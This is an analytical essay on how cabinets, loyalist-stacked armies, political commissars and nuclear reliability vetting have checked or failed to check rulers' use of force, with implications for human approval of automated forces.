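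The cabinet meeting began at 10:17 p.m. and, by most accounts, lasted about five minutes. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon explained his purpose briefly, gave no details such as who would command, and gave the ministers no chance to express their views. According to Kim Tong-hyung (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, he had called eleven cabinet members, and nine others received no call or heard too late.

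The participants disagree about who objected. The Asia Business Daily's *At the Impeachment Witness Stand* reports that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo testified that everyone was worried and tried to stop Yoon, while Kim Yong-hyun said that some members had agreed. The Korea Times' *Cabinet members felt frozen with fear* (2025) reports that only the finance and foreign ministers explicitly raised their hands against the decree. One minister reportedly wondered, "What if the military seizes my home?" Ministers explaining their silence after a failed coup have reason to stress their fear, but it was a reasonable fear with soldiers about to deploy.

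The clearest way for ministers to refuse was to withhold their countersignatures. But Yoon announced martial law without the countersignatures, and the troops moved because nothing in the military chain of command made their orders depend on a signed proclamation. Ministers might also have refused by staying away. Prosecutors argued that Yoon first called only six ministers and summoned more at Han's suggestion to reach a quorum. If so, even those who came to object helped make the meeting look valid, though they may not have known it. According to Financial News, one minister testified that Han had phoned to hurry her along, and that she learned the reason only when she arrived and asked Lee.

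The assembly was harder to control because its members owed their seats to voters. The main opposition party held 170 of the 300 seats (Asia News Network, *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo*, 2025). Lifting martial law takes a majority of all members, or 151 votes, so that party could lift it alone. But the legislators still needed access to one building, and police sealed it off. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members had gathered. Kim also had counterintelligence officers locate fourteen people for possible arrest, including the speaker and party leaders.

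Some legislators climbed the walls to get in, and those who reached the chamber voted the decree down. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The court said the vote succeeded only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police. The soldiers had no formal power to approve the operation, but it needed their labour, and many withheld part of it. Robots that carried out the same orders promptly would have removed this check, although we can't say how much of the credit belongs to the soldiers rather than the crowd.

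The courts have since punished President Yoon for bypassing his ministers. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included violating cabinet members' right to deliberate and falsifying the proclamation afterwards to hide the lapse. He has also appealed against a life sentence for insurrection, and the Seoul High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

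Consenting also carried legal risk. JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* reports that the trial court sentenced the national police chief to twelve years and the Seoul police chief to ten. The ministers' position is less settled. Han received fifteen years on appeal, partly for convening the cabinet to legitimise the decree, but the Supreme Court overturned that conviction by 9 to 3 in November 2026. Prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. An official deciding whether to refuse would have had to weigh the immediate danger of refusing against a prosecution for consenting that could come only if the president failed.

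In a related case, an appeals court on 4 December 2026 sentenced Yoon and Kim to 23 years each and Yeo to ten over covert drone flights to Pyongyang in October 2024 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Prosecutors said the flights were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Because the operation was secret, the assembly had no chance to object beforehand. According to the special counsel, the plan failed only because North Korea did not respond with military action.

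## How have rulers filled armed forces with loyalists, and did it work?

Many of the soldiers and police whom Yoon sent to South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024 carried out their orders slowly. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, had more success against his own parliament in December 1999. The assembly was days away from a vote to curb his powers, and its speaker, Hassan al-Turabi, wanted to let a two-thirds majority depose a president. Soldiers and tanks surrounded the building, and Bashir dismissed Turabi and dissolved the assembly. Allen (2019), in *Unpacking Ethnic Stacking*, credits his success to his support in the armed forces, whose upper ranks he had spent ten years filling with loyalists.

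Political scientists call this coup-proofing, which means arranging armed forces so that they cannot or will not overthrow the ruler. A veto over the use of force depends on a slightly different behavior, which is people declining to act for the ruler. Researchers know more about coups than about refusals, partly because a coup attempt makes the news and an order that someone quietly fails to carry out often doesn't.

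### Kin, guards and informers

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), which later studies build on, examined Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and about half succeeded. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone. Yet Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq since 1979, were both still ruling when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats.

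The three regimes used similar methods. They gave the posts from which someone could launch a coup to relatives or members of the ruler's tribe or sect, and demanded less loyalty from everyone else. They built a second armed force alongside the regular army. Several security agencies with overlapping duties watched the army and one another, and reported separately to the leadership. Quinlivan adds that the regimes encouraged professional skill in the regular army and funded all these measures.

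Quinlivan calculated how many security personnel a ruler could draw from his most trusted group. Asad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up about 12% of Syrians. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered about 14 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States had slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, while keeping order in an internal conflict, as in Northern Ireland, might require 20 security personnel per 1,000.

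Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, was far smaller, at about 0.1% of Iraqis. In a country of some 22 million, that is about 22,000 people, perhaps 3,000 of them men aged 20 to 39. A division needs roughly 10,000 lower-ranking troops, so the tribe could not have filled even one. But it had more than enough men for the most important commands and could have filled an approval loop of five or twenty people many times over.

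Outsiders may find it hard to see such ties. In 1976 the Iraqi regime, embarrassed by how many of its leaders came from Saddam's home town of Tikrit, banned public figures from using names that revealed their tribe or origin. The ruling Baath Party still recorded its members' tribes, and Saddam used these records to put trusted men in key posts and sideline those he suspected. A published list of approvers could likewise look varied to the public while the ruler knows who is related to whom.

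A second armed force, or parallel guard, answers directly to the ruler, outside the regular chain of command. It needs to be loyal, close to the capital and well enough armed to stop a mutinous unit on its way there, but it doesn't need to be able to defeat the whole army. Syria had two such divisions in 1998, alongside nine regular ones. Saudi Arabia stationed large units of its National Guard between the capital and the regular army, and recruited them from tribes that had supported the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929. When Iraq committed its Republican Guard to the war with Iran in 1980, it sent one unit back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

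Overlapping security agencies make it risky to discuss disobedience. An officer who sounds out a colleague can't tell which agency will hear about it, and an agency chief who keeps a plot quiet must worry that a rival will report it first. The same arrangement would discourage approvers from discussing an order they all thought unlawful.

### Stacking the top or the whole army

Ethnic stacking means recruiting or promoting members of the ruler's own ethnic group to secure loyalty. Political scientist Kristen Harkness led work on a dataset covering every African country from decolonisation to 2018. According to the University of St Andrews' *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021), about 32% of African leaders had stacked their security institutions. These leaders differed in how far down the hierarchy they stacked.

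| What the leader did | Average time in power |
|---|---|
| No stacking | 71.5 months |
| Stacked only the highest ranks | 132.1 months |
| Stacked the whole officer corps | 111.1 months |
| Stacked down to the rank and file | 97.0 months |
| Created and personally controlled a paramilitary unit from his own group | 147.7 months |

Leaders who stacked only the top ranks lasted almost three years longer on average than those who stacked the entire army. Leaders who relied on a smaller group within their own ethnic group, such as a clan, lasted longest, at 186 months.

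These averages do not show that stacking kept anyone in power. If stacking had no effect but took three years to carry out, every leader who fell within three years would count as someone who didn't stack, and every leader in the stacking group would already have survived for three. Stacking would therefore appear to help. Regime type also distorts the comparison. Harkness found almost no stacking under leaders of more consolidated democracies, who may leave after a term or two because they lose an election or reach a term limit.

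The danger rulers face explains the differences between the levels better than the time stacking takes. A ruler who already faces mutinies may extend stacking down the ranks out of desperation, then fall because of the mutinies. If time were the explanation, leaders who stacked the entire rank and file should have stayed in power especially long, since that takes longer than replacing a few generals, yet they had the shortest average tenure of the three groups. The figures are at least consistent with a ruler gaining little by stacking below the top.

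Shutting whole groups out of army jobs gives them a grievance, which Harkness warns could lead to protest, insurgency or terrorism. ADF's *Ethnic Stacking Fuels Coups* (2020) quotes her as writing that some African countries use ethnic loyalty to control only the highest ranks, often taking great care to keep the lower ranks inclusive.

### How Bashir did it

Bashir, an army officer, took power in June 1989 in a coup planned by an Islamist party. According to Allen, he started with purges. In April 1990 his government executed 28 officers over an alleged plot, and within five years he had forced up to a third of the officer corps into retirement, targeting men outside the party. Several groups of officers later plotted against him, but none got much beyond planning.

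He then filled the senior ranks almost entirely from the Arab tribes of the Nile valley north of Khartoum. The three main tribes made up about 5% of Sudan's population. He did much less of this in the lower ranks. Conscription applied to all young people, and men from western regions such as Darfur had long supplied up to 60% of the enlisted ranks.

The new regime also created a parallel force, the Popular Defence Forces, with its own command. By 1996 it had 150,000 members against the army's 80,000. It fought badly, and young men went to great lengths to avoid serving in it. Bashir and Turabi competed for control of it until 1997, when the army gained control of its internal appointments and a northern general who reported to Bashir took charge of mobilisation. Two years later, when Turabi moved against him in parliament, Bashir had loyal men at the top of both forces.

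Filling the top ranks with loyalists did not stop ordinary soldiers from refusing orders. Southerners in the army hesitated to kill other southerners in Sudan's civil war. When rebels in Darfur destroyed the aircraft at a government base in 2003, leaders in Khartoum doubted that the army's many Darfuri soldiers would fight there. The government instead paid and armed Arab militias, which attacked civilians on a huge scale. Enlisted men had something like a veto, but Bashir could get around it by finding others to do the killing.

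Allen chose Sudan because its stacking was extreme, so the case is useful for seeing how the method works but a poor guide to how often it succeeds. Stacking eventually failed to protect Bashir, whose own generals removed him in April 2019 after months of protest.

### What a parallel guard buys

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018), the best-known test of parallel forces, combines data on many countries' security forces with sixteen case studies of coup attempts. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had balanced the army with other armed units, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. Members of a presidential guard or militia can expect new rulers to disband or demote them. Plotters also found it harder to coordinate across separate forces, but this mattered less.

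But rulers with parallel forces did not face fewer coup attempts, and attempts were more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. The natural explanation is that army officers resent a rival and act before it becomes strong. De Bruin could not rule out the reverse, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her later book. Rulers may create a new force because they already sense a plot.

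The type of force also seems to matter. In the book, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant effect. A leader who creates a guard can still be overthrown, as Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah was by the army in 1966. De Bruin also found that armed counterweights make a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war. Sudan had a similar conflict in 2023, when the army went to war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary that had grown out of the Darfur militias.

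Presidential guards also help by making leaders harder to capture during a coup. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were significantly more likely to succeed. They were much less likely to capture him when a guard independent of the regular military was stationed nearby.

Coup-proofing, then, seems to help rulers survive coup attempts more than it deters them. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, similarly concludes that coup-proofing extends rulers' time in office while the underlying risk of a coup stays high.

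### Do loyalists refuse less often?

Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, argue that forces loyal enough to protect a ruler from a coup are usually also willing to fire on a crowd for him. Officers who owe their careers to one man expect to lose everything if he falls, so they have little reason to switch sides. In data on dictatorships, security forces with closer personal ties to the ruler were more likely to repress protests.

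They also found that people living under such forces were less likely to start a mass uprising. This makes refusals hard to compare across countries. If only the largest or bravest movements confront a loyal force, that force faces harder tests than others do, and counting refusals would understate its loyalty.

Julien Morency-Laflamme compared the uprisings in two neighbouring West African countries, Benin in 1989–90 and Togo in 1990–93. Togo's president had stacked his army with loyalists, who had a strong stake in keeping him in power and did so. They had good reason to fear change, since a national conference called for the forced retirement of many senior officers and the arrest of some close to the president. Benin's ruler had instead balanced factions against one another, which left room for officers to ally with the opposition. By one estimate, 90% of military personnel had stopped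 supporting him by the end.

Morency-Laflamme attributes this partly to how the rulers staffed their armies and partly to the opposition's unity, its non-violence and its promises to protect soldiers' interests. Two countries are too few to separate these causes cleanly. But the contrast suggests that giving officers a privileged position prevents refusals better than setting them against one another.

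Studies of many countries partly support this. *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect where the ruler had used a broad set of coup-proofing measures. Dividing an army can cause resentment and make soldiers harder to supervise, so a regime that looks very stable may collapse quickly once protests begin.

Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, replies that dividing the armed forces does not in itself cause defections. A government may divide its forces because it fears them, or because it wants specialists for different jobs, as India does with its conventional army and its counterinsurgency units. He studied 928 campaign-years (each one year of one opposition campaign) from 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. His index of specialisation starts at 3 for an undivided force. In an otherwise average country with a low risk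 of coups, moving from 3 to 5 cut the predicted chance of a defection from 76% to 14%. Where coup risk was high, more division probably increased defections.

Dworschak argues that soldiers don't want to be on the losing side. Tunisia's army disliked putting down unrest in 1978 and 1984, but it was well funded and obeyed. A later president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor, and in 2011 the units least able to handle large protests defected first.

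The size of the drop deserves some caution. Defections occurred in 22% of the campaign-years with a known outcome, so a 76% baseline describes an unusual country. The model had to estimate more than a third of the outcomes because they were missing. The highest values on the index all come from India, and leaving it out weakens the result slightly.

A bigger problem for studying vetoes is that Dworschak counts only forces that openly join the opposition as defectors. An officer who reports a broken radio or arrives too late to clear a square has not defected by that definition, but may have blocked the use of force. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separate these kinds of disloyalty. They found that shirking, public criticism and withdrawal of support were more common when opposition campaigns were non-violent, while desertion and switching sides were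 more common when campaigns were violent. They tested the effect of the opposition's methods, not the ruler's staffing, so their study does not settle whether stacked forces shirk less. But their results suggest that a study of open defection would miss much of the refusal to act against peaceful protesters.

*Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) tested whether armies drawn from the whole population refuse more often, using data on more than 36,000 protest-days in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. It found no evidence that conscript armies were less violent towards protesters, and only weak evidence of less violence where a larger share of the population served. Governments with conscription were also more likely to send soldiers against protests. Governments may pick their most reliable units for this work, whatever the rest of the army is like. A ruler who can choose which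 approver receives a request could do the same.

The evidence suggests that loyalists at the top make refusal less likely, mainly because of what they stand to lose. The evidence is weaker on the size of this effect, and weakest on quiet refusals.

### What loyalty costs

Rulers who choose commanders for loyalty usually get less competent ones. A capable general is more useful in a war but also better at judging when a plot might succeed. Limiting the search to relatives or one tribe also excludes most of the country's talented people. Chin and colleagues, citing the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, write that personally loyal forces may be less competent. Such forces may fight badly, or gather such poor intelligence that they punish people at random. Quinlivan likewise found that coup-proofing reduced the military power of the states he studied.

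This loss of competence limits how far a ruler can fill the armed forces with loyalists. A ruler who faces a dangerous neighbour can't give every command to relatives. But as Chin and colleagues point out, shooting unarmed protesters takes much less skill than fighting another army, so incompetence matters least in repressing protest, which is also where the power to veto an order matters most.

If Dworschak is right that soldiers abandon a government they think will lose, a force chosen only for loyalty may become disloyal because it is bad at its job. Ben Ali kept his army weak so that it would be less able to overthrow him, but it was also less willing to save him.

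Automated force could remove most of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. If machines find targets and coordinate attacks well, a ruler can choose the people who approve their use for loyalty rather than military skill. He would still need capable engineers and analysts, who could obstruct him. But he would no longer need able commanders at every level, the people coup-proofing rulers found hardest to replace with relatives.

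### Packing a loop instead of an army

If a few loyal generals are enough to control an army, an approval loop with a few posts is easy to pack with loyalists. The ruler's main difficulty is telling who is really loyal. Suppose he fills every seat in a joint approval loop with people he believes are loyal, but he misjudges some of them, and each of those refuses an unlawful order 20% of the time.

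| Seats | He misjudges 1 in 20 | He misjudges 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 5% chance of a block | 23% chance of a block |
| Twenty | 18% chance of a block | 64% chance of a block |

Kin and old comrades are valuable to a ruler because he misjudges them less often. Adding seats makes the approval loop harder to pack, because he has more chances to make a mistake and must look beyond the people he knows best. The error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes his mistakes are independent. Even so, a ruler would find it much harder to pack a large loop with loyal strangers than a small one with loyal relatives.

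An automated unit with its own approvers could also work as a parallel guard. But by Dworschak's distinction, a country that creates a separate command for drones may simply want specialists. The warning signs would be those that Quinlivan described in the Middle East: a force based near the capital, staffed through personal ties, and reporting to the ruler without going through the defence ministry.

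Machines differ from soldiers in ways that limit the comparison with armies. They belong to no ethnic group, don't resent anyone's promotion, and don't desert, shirk or join the crowd when the ruler seems to be losing. Bashir had loyal generals but still had to worry about soldiers from Darfur, whereas a ruler with loyal approvers and obedient machines has no enlisted ranks to worry about. In this respect, findings from human armies probably understate how much he gains by filling the top posts with loyalists.

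In other respects, filling the top ranks with loyalists may work less well with automated forces than it did in these cases. The African leaders who stacked only the top ranks could offer everyone else jobs and pay in the lower ones, which may be part of why they lasted so long. Robots create far fewer such jobs, so excluded groups would have less reason to accept being shut out of the top. Regular army officers could still resent an automated rival, and they might try to act before it was ready, as De Bruin's findings on new forces suggest.

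The approvers are still human, with careers to protect and opinions about who will win. If soldiers refuse orders mainly when they expect the ruler to fall, approvers of a force that never deserts will have less reason to expect that, and may consent more readily than a general would. They could also turn the force against the ruler. Plotters would have to win over many men in a guard of ten thousand, but might need only five approvers to take control of an automated force. A ruler who depends on so few people has good reason to have each of them watched, as communist parties did when they placed political commissars beside their commanders.

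## What does a party officer beside the commander check?

A political commissar is an officer whom a ruling party places in a military unit to share or supervise command. When an order needs both signatures, the commissar and the commander form a joint approval loop. The arrangement makes it hard for a commander to turn his troops against the party, but it does little to stop the party from using them against anyone else.

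### What the commissar's signature meant

The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in 1917, had few trained officers. Whitewood (2012), in *The Red Army and the Terror*, reports that three quarters of Red Army officers in 1918 came from the old Imperial Army, many of them conscripts. Leon Trotsky, who ran the army as war commissar, gave important posts only to those whose families lived on Soviet territory, where the state could take revenge on the families. He also tried to put a commissar beside each of these officers to countersign the officer's orders, though at first he had too few commissars.

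Trotsky set out the rules in an order of April 1918, reprinted as *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (1918). An order from a military council was valid only if at least one commissar signed it along with the commanders. By signing, he vouched that the order had an operational purpose, not a counterrevolutionary one. A commissar who thought an attack was foolish had to let it go ahead and complain to the council above. He could countermand an order only if he had grounds to suspect a counterrevolutionary motive. Once he had signed, he had to make sure the troops obeyed, and if he knowingly allowed disobedience he faced dismissal and prosecution.

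Under these rules, the commissar was a check only against treason. He could not refuse an order on the grounds that it was illegal or cruel. Trotsky threatened to punish commissars who let soldiers disobey, but set no penalty for signing an unlawful order.

Some distrust of the old officers was reasonable. Mikhail Muravyov, who commanded the eastern front, mutinied in July 1918. But Whitewood cites figures from the historian Orlando Figes showing that between August and November 1919, 60 former Imperial officers deserted to the enemy, compared with 373 other officers. Former Imperial officers made up about half the officer corps that year, so the group the party trusted least deserted far less often. The commissars and the threat to the officers' families may have been part of the reason.

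### Why the Soviet Union kept changing the rule

In 1925 Trotsky's successor, Mikhail Frunze, began to replace dual command with single command, in which the commander alone signs military orders. Connolly (1981), in *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command*, a US Army student paper, explains that the army made the change unit by unit, depending on how politically reliable each commander seemed. The party could drop the second signature because it increasingly trusted its commanders. By 1925 more than three quarters of corps commanders were party members, as were almost half of those at lower levels. Political assistants stayed on but countersigned only orders about party matters. By 1931 every unit had single command.

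That trust collapsed in 1937. The secret police were forcing officers to confess to an imaginary military plot, and in May the Politburo ended single command. Commanders and commissars both signed orders again, according to *An Outline of Soviet Military Law*. Whitewood sees the decision to end single command as a sign of Stalin's growing distrust. In June a closed military court condemned the army's leading strategist, Mikhail Tukhachevsky, and seven other senior officers, who were shot at once. The purge also reached the commissars, so Stalin evidently did not trust them either.

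Dual command then contributed to the Red Army's poor performance against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, though the purge of experienced officers probably did much of the damage too. In August 1940 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which issued Soviet decrees, restored single command. *An Outline of Soviet Military Law* links this change to a belief that having two commanders had caused the chaos in the war with Finland. The Presidium's official explanation, in *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), was that the commissars had already fulfilled their basic tasks.

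Eleven months later, with German forces deep inside the country, the Presidium brought the commissars back. Its *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) presents them largely as help for overburdened commanders, but it also gave them "rigid control" over whether units carried out orders from above. Connolly links their return to the defeats at the front and to the welcome the Germans received in Ukraine.

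In October 1942 the Presidium abolished the commissars for the last time. It admitted in *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) that the system had grown out of "a certain distrust" of officers during the Civil War. It declared that commanders had since proved their loyalty in battle, and that keeping the commissars could become a "drag" on running the troops. Some commissars took command posts, and political deputies then served under the commanders.

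Soviet leaders wanted a second signature when they feared their own officers, and gave it up when they trusted the officers more or when keeping it might make them lose a war. None of the three decrees mentions protecting civilians from the army.

### How China's army makes a decision

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Communist Party rather than the state, and still has dual command. *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army* (Li, 2022), a brief for the East Asian Institute in Singapore, describes how dual command works in regiments and larger units.

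A party standing committee in each unit decides all important matters, including military ones, by discussion and vote. Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, says this committee usually has five or six members. The commissar normally leads it as secretary, with the commander as his deputy. Outside the committee, the two have equal grade and can co-sign orders. The commander carries out the committee's military decisions and the commissar its political ones, with a political department that handles matters such as personnel, propaganda and party organisation.

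According to *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army analysis, the staff drafts a battle plan and the committee reviews it. The political officer then approves it for the party, and the commander gives final approval. In a crisis or war, the commander may act without consulting the committee but must later report how he used this power. Lim concedes that the definition of an emergency can be too vague.

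The commissar's veto is weaker than the two-signature requirement implies. The committee decides by vote, and according to the US Army analysis, both leaders are supposed to accept the result as final. A commissar who loses the vote therefore has to help carry out a decision he opposed. Lim reports that some scholars think commissars have always been subordinate in practice, partly because commanders and their subordinates outnumber the political officers, but considers the evidence for this uncertain.

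The army draws most of its commissars from its own officers. Allen, Chao and Kinsella (2013), in *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*, explain that many start as junior officers on the command track who joined the party as cadets. They generally take their first political post without formal training for it. The party's Central Military Commission appoints the commissars of the navy and air force. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and has since shrunk it through purges. Li adds, in the book chapter *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army*, that military professionals on the commission recommend most candidates for promotion, and that top leaders interview only the most senior.

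Political officers are rated by other political officers higher in their own hierarchy, not by the commanders they work beside. After 2015 Xi took discipline out of that hierarchy by having inspectors, prosecutors and military courts report to him as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

Sources disagree about how much power the commissar has over the commander's career. Lim writes that the commissar comments on the commander's performance to the commander's superior. According to the US Army analysis, the commissar gives no specific input to the commander's evaluation but does report on his loyalty. The difference may not matter much to a commander, since a bad loyalty report could presumably end his career too.

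### Do commissars watch the army or belong to it?

Li argues that the army has largely absorbed the people who are supposed to supervise it. Commissars wear its uniform, draw its pay and rely on it for promotion. They report to military superiors, not to civilian party officials. A commissar who exposes his unit's failures damages his own record, so he has good reason to help the commander hide them. Li draws on the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that supervisors are usually half-hearted unless a separate career path rewards them for finding problems.

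Li's main evidence is Xi's campaign against corruption, in which investigators have pursued as many political officers as other officers. Li, writing for the Indian research organisation ORCA, gives the example of Zhang Yang. Xi appointed Zhang in 2012 to run the army's political department, and Zhang later came under investigation.

Others think the system still works for the party. The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* (2023) argues that dual command can secure loyalty "with little room for error", though it may reduce speed and innovation. It says the Chinese communists briefly gave up the system in the late 1930s and Mao Zedong restored it when disloyalty rose, but it gives no figures for that rise.

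These views conflict less than they seem to, because covering up corruption is different from covering up a coup. A commissar who shares bribes with his commander may still report a plot against Xi, since he could be killed for keeping quiet. The corruption cases are therefore weak evidence of whether he would stop a coup. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how many political officers there are, and investigators who answer to Xi choose the cases.

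Xi seems to share some of Li's doubts, since he separated the inspectors from the officers they inspect. The inspectors are now more independent of the army, but not of Xi.

### Party control of AI-enabled command

Chinese military writers expect AI to take over part of the commander's work. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that they assume officers and AI will come to make decisions together. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes their hopes for an eventual "command brain" and lists political risk among the obstacles. It also suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could push China's leaders towards AI-enabled command. An article in The Runway, an Australian air force publication, argues that Xi's purges are making the army rely more on AI.

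In public, these writers insist that a human must make the final decision. An analysis in War on the Rocks counted articles in a Chinese military newspaper that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But the newspaper's AI coverage also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share rose only from about 5% to 6%. The count doesn't show what role the writers would give the commissar or the party committee.

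Speed may affect the party officer's role more than doctrine does. Dual command can delay decisions, and the US Army analysis reports that the PLA is looking at AI to speed them up. If automated fighting left no time for the committee to meet, commanders might use their emergency power routinely, and the party would mostly check their decisions afterward. The party could instead build its limits into the software beforehand, in which case the important second approval would come from whoever signed off on the software.

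### A second key for whom?

Lim, a major in Singapore's army, argues in an article published by Marine Corps University Press that Western militaries dismiss commissars too quickly. He accepts that two equal leaders can cause delay and confusion, and that one may go along with the other to keep the peace. But he says that most military decisions are not urgent, and that written orders can reduce the confusion. He also thinks a political officer could help commanders connect operations with political goals, which critics say the United States failed to do in Vietnam and the Middle East. He argues that Western commanders already accept limits from lawyers and foreign policy advisers, so they have little reason to reject limits from political officers.

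Lim does not want to copy the Chinese system. The political officer he proposes would keep operations in line with political aims, not discipline people for their opinions. The officer would serve at regiment or brigade level and above, and could rank one step below the commander. Armies could start by testing the post in exercises. Lim leaves open whether to recruit civilians or soldiers.

This design answers many practical objections, but it assumes that the military should follow the political direction of the party in power. If that party gives an unlawful order, an officer whose job is to keep the unit in line with the party's aims has little reason to object.

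Requiring a party officer to approve a commander's orders protects the ruling party from the army, but not the public from the party. When China's leaders sent troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, one commander, General Xu Qinxian, refused. A commissar doing his job as the party defined it would have helped carry out the order.

Adding a commissar can weaken an existing check. Suppose a commander acting alone would refuse an unlawful order from the party 20% of the time, but only 10% of the time if a commissar is reporting on his loyalty. Suppose also that the commissar never refuses such an order. Requiring both signatures then lowers the chance that the order is blocked from 20% to 10%. Yet the same commissar might block nearly every order supporting a coup against the party.

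### Could an embedded officer protect the law?

Lim compares the commissar to a military legal adviser, since both restrict what a commander may do. But the lawyer applies the law, which also binds the government, while the commissar applies the wishes of the governing party. The American lawyer, who serves on the commander's personal staff, also has less power than the commissar and can only advise.

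| | Chinese commissar | US legal adviser | An officer who could protect the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Keep the unit loyal to the party | Advise on the law | Refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them |
| Power over an order | Co-signature and a committee vote | Advice only | A required signature |
| Career | Inside the army | Inside the army | Separate from the army |
| Reports to | Political officers higher up | The commander | A body that neither the commander nor the ruler controls |

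Requiring the lawyer's signature would not be enough, because Li's argument about commissars applies to any officer who depends on the army for promotion. A lawyer in that position might learn to find every order lawful. By Downs's reasoning, the lawyer would need a separate career, with superiors who reward justified objections. Rewarding every objection would encourage lawyers to block lawful orders.

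The lawyer would also need an appointing authority outside the ruler's control, such as a court or a legislature that the ruler's party does not dominate. Xi's inspectors bypass the army but report to Xi, so they give no protection against him. The lawyer should also face punishment for knowingly approving an unlawful order, whereas Trotsky punished commissars who let soldiers disobey.

Taiwan has already changed whom its political officers serve. Allen and colleagues describe how the ruling Nationalist Party re-established commissars in 1950 and used them to ensure that only party loyalists could advance in the armed forces. After martial law ended in 1987, the military opened to members of opposition parties, and political officers owed their loyalty to the state rather than to any party. But they also lost most of their power. By 2013 they attended only meetings about their own work and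 could not interfere in operations, so the party had lost its veto and the officers had no new one to protect the law.

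## When does vetting for reliability become a test of loyalty?

Communist parties openly screened officers for loyalty to the party. The United States screens the people who handle its nuclear weapons for reliability, checking that they are sober, stable, solvent and competent. But a person who might refuse an order is also unreliable in a sense, so a screen meant to keep out drunks and spies can also keep out the people most likely to use a veto.

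### Who may handle a nuclear weapon

The Department of Defense uses its Personnel Reliability Program to decide who may work with American nuclear weapons. The program's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), covers missile crews, bomber pilots, submarine commanders, and the people who maintain the weapons, guard them or handle launch codes. It applies only within the department, so it doesn't cover the president, who gives the launch order.

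A certifying official, normally the unit's commander, judges each candidate. The official reads a background investigation and the candidate's personnel file, takes advice from medical staff who review the health records, and interviews the candidate in person. Everyone in the programme takes drug tests, undergoes a new investigation every five years, and must report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues. People in designated command-and-control posts also take random polygraph tests about possible spying, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

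Most of the criteria concern competence, health and honesty. But candidates must also show "allegiance to the United States" and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and the official must remove anyone whose reliability he or she no longer trusts. The U.S. Air Force's revised version of the manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, is meant to let these officials decide more efficiently.

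An official who decertifies someone must give written reasons within 15 working days. A more senior reviewing official then has 15 working days to confirm or reject the decision. This reviewer isn't very independent, because they normally certified the official who made the decision. Only the head of the service or agency can reinstate someone, so the whole process stays inside the Defense Department.

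Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, published the department's yearly totals:

| Year | Certified | Decertified | Share | Year | Certified | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% | 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1976 | 115,855 | 4,966 | 4.3% | 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1977 | 118,988 | 4,973 | 4.2% | 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
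| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% | 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1979 | 119,198 | 5,712 | 4.8% | 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% | 1988 | 82,736 | 2,294 | 2.8% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% | 1989 | 76,588 | 2,392 | 3.1% |
| 1982 | 105,288 | 5,210 | 4.9% | 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

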